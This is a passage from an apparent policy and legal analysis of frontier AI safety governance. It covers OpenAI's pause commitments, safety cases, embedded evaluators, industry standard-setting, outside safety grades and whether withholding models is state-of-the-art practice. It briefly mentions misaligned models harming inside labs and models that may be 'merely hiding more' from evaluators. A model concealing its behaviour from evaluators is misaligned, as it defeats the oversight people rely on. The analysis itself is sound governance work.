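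OpenAI's older promise to halt is harder to assess. Under its 2025 framework, it must stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards that would meet that level. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. It had been strengthening the safeguards for weeks, so the release doesn't necessarily mean that it ignored its promise. But OpenAI both writes the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough, so outsiders cannot tell how much the promise affected what it did.

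### Safety cases and evaluators inside the company

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also said that models must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release, and that these requirements slow OpenAI's releases.

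The Code already requires signatories to assess risks during development, but allows lighter evaluations until the model approaches the market. Making a safety case before training continues would move the demanding part of the assessment earlier, to a point where a misaligned model could do harm inside the laboratory. If other providers accept this practice, it could become best practice within a year or two. OpenAI's concession about rigour suggests that the forefront for now is a well-organised argument with known gaps, not a proof. A plaintiff could also use OpenAI's statement against any developer that trained without a safety case, including OpenAI.

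In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company with access much like an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see the raw training records that METR said outsiders need in order to tell whether a model is behaving better or merely hiding more. At the end of November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory, along with risk assessments before training and independent tests. Under his proposal, regulators could block a release or even internal training. The pledges by two leading signatories make it easier to argue that embedding is feasible, but nobody will know how much it adds until the evaluators publish what they could see and change.

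Companies may also try to write the standard together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI hopes international standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Shared definitions would help with OpenAI's complaint that it paused without knowing what its rivals were doing. But if only providers approve the body's standards, those standards are best practice in the Code's sense, however strict, and an outsider could still show that the state of the art goes further. An agreement among competitors to delay models could also infringe Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that limit technical development unless they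 meet conditions for exemption. A rule made by legislators would avoid this problem.

OpenAI's first suggestion for a common measure shows how hard the drafting will be. OpenAI proposes that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability limit, and that the limits be based partly on *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts the next words of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures, which come from its internal code, so such a measure would fail the Oxford memo's verifiability criterion.

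### Outside graders

Independent ratings offer a comparison that does not rely on what providers accept. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies from A to F in six areas. The experts use public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got more than a D for "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping control of AI that matches or surpasses people. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ overall, and again no company got more than a D for existential safety.

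SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores companies on how well they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%, and OpenAI 33%, and rated no company better than "weak". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by ailabwatch, is similarly critical. It praises the 2025 framework as clearer than the old one and as the first to deal seriously with misaligned models inside the company. But it calls the framework "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", partly because OpenAI rarely states how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

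Neither index rated any company's plan for loss of control as adequate in 2025. Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's rewrite and the pauses of 2026, and a sceptic may discount grades from a campaigning organisation. Still, the highest-graded company got a C+, so "as good as the leaders" can be a low standard.

### Is holding back part of the state of the art?

If two leading developers have paused training and abandoned a release, a regulator might tell a third that holding back is now an available measure. The Code's glossary supports this to some extent, because the forefront covers "governance" as well as research and technology. Holding back is technically easy, and developers can no longer claim that commercial pressure makes it impossible. Outsiders can verify that a company has not released a model, but not that it has stopped training one. In a negligence case, a developer could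 not truthfully say that no one in its industry ever holds back.

However, the pauses were voluntary and mostly short, and the companies chose when to end them. They are also poor precedents for the hardest case, in which a finished model has passed its tests but the tests cannot be trusted. No company in the table withheld such a model for that reason. GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on its tests, and GPT-6 Astra remained on sale in its place. Anthropic's November delay came before the next model existed.

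The better objection is that withholding a model is a decision, not a method. Providers use state-of-the-art methods to find out what a model can do, then decide what to do about it. If withholding counted as the state of the art in safety, no other measure could surpass it, because a model that nobody runs harms nobody. The most advanced provider would be one that never released anything, and regulators could not use the standard to identify which models to worry about. The Code treats risk analysis (Commitment 3) separately from the decision to proceed (Commitment 4).

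The objection does not apply to the *ability* to hold back, because that is a method of governance. Signatories must have a Framework that is at least state of the art. After 2026, such a Framework should arguably include conditions that trigger a pause in training, a named person or group with the power to order it, and a description of the evidence needed to resume. A provider whose Framework describes how it will release models but not how it would stop has fallen behind what two of its competitors have shown to be workable. This would be a real but modest duty, because a provider could have an excellent procedure for stopping and never use it.

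Regulators and courts should be careful about turning each voluntary pause into a new minimum, because a company that expects this may not want to pause first. In American law, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already addresses part of this problem. A plaintiff cannot use precautions that a defendant took after an accident to prove negligence, but can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack would therefore be poor evidence that it was careless in July. The rule generally does not protect a competitor that had the same warning and carried on.
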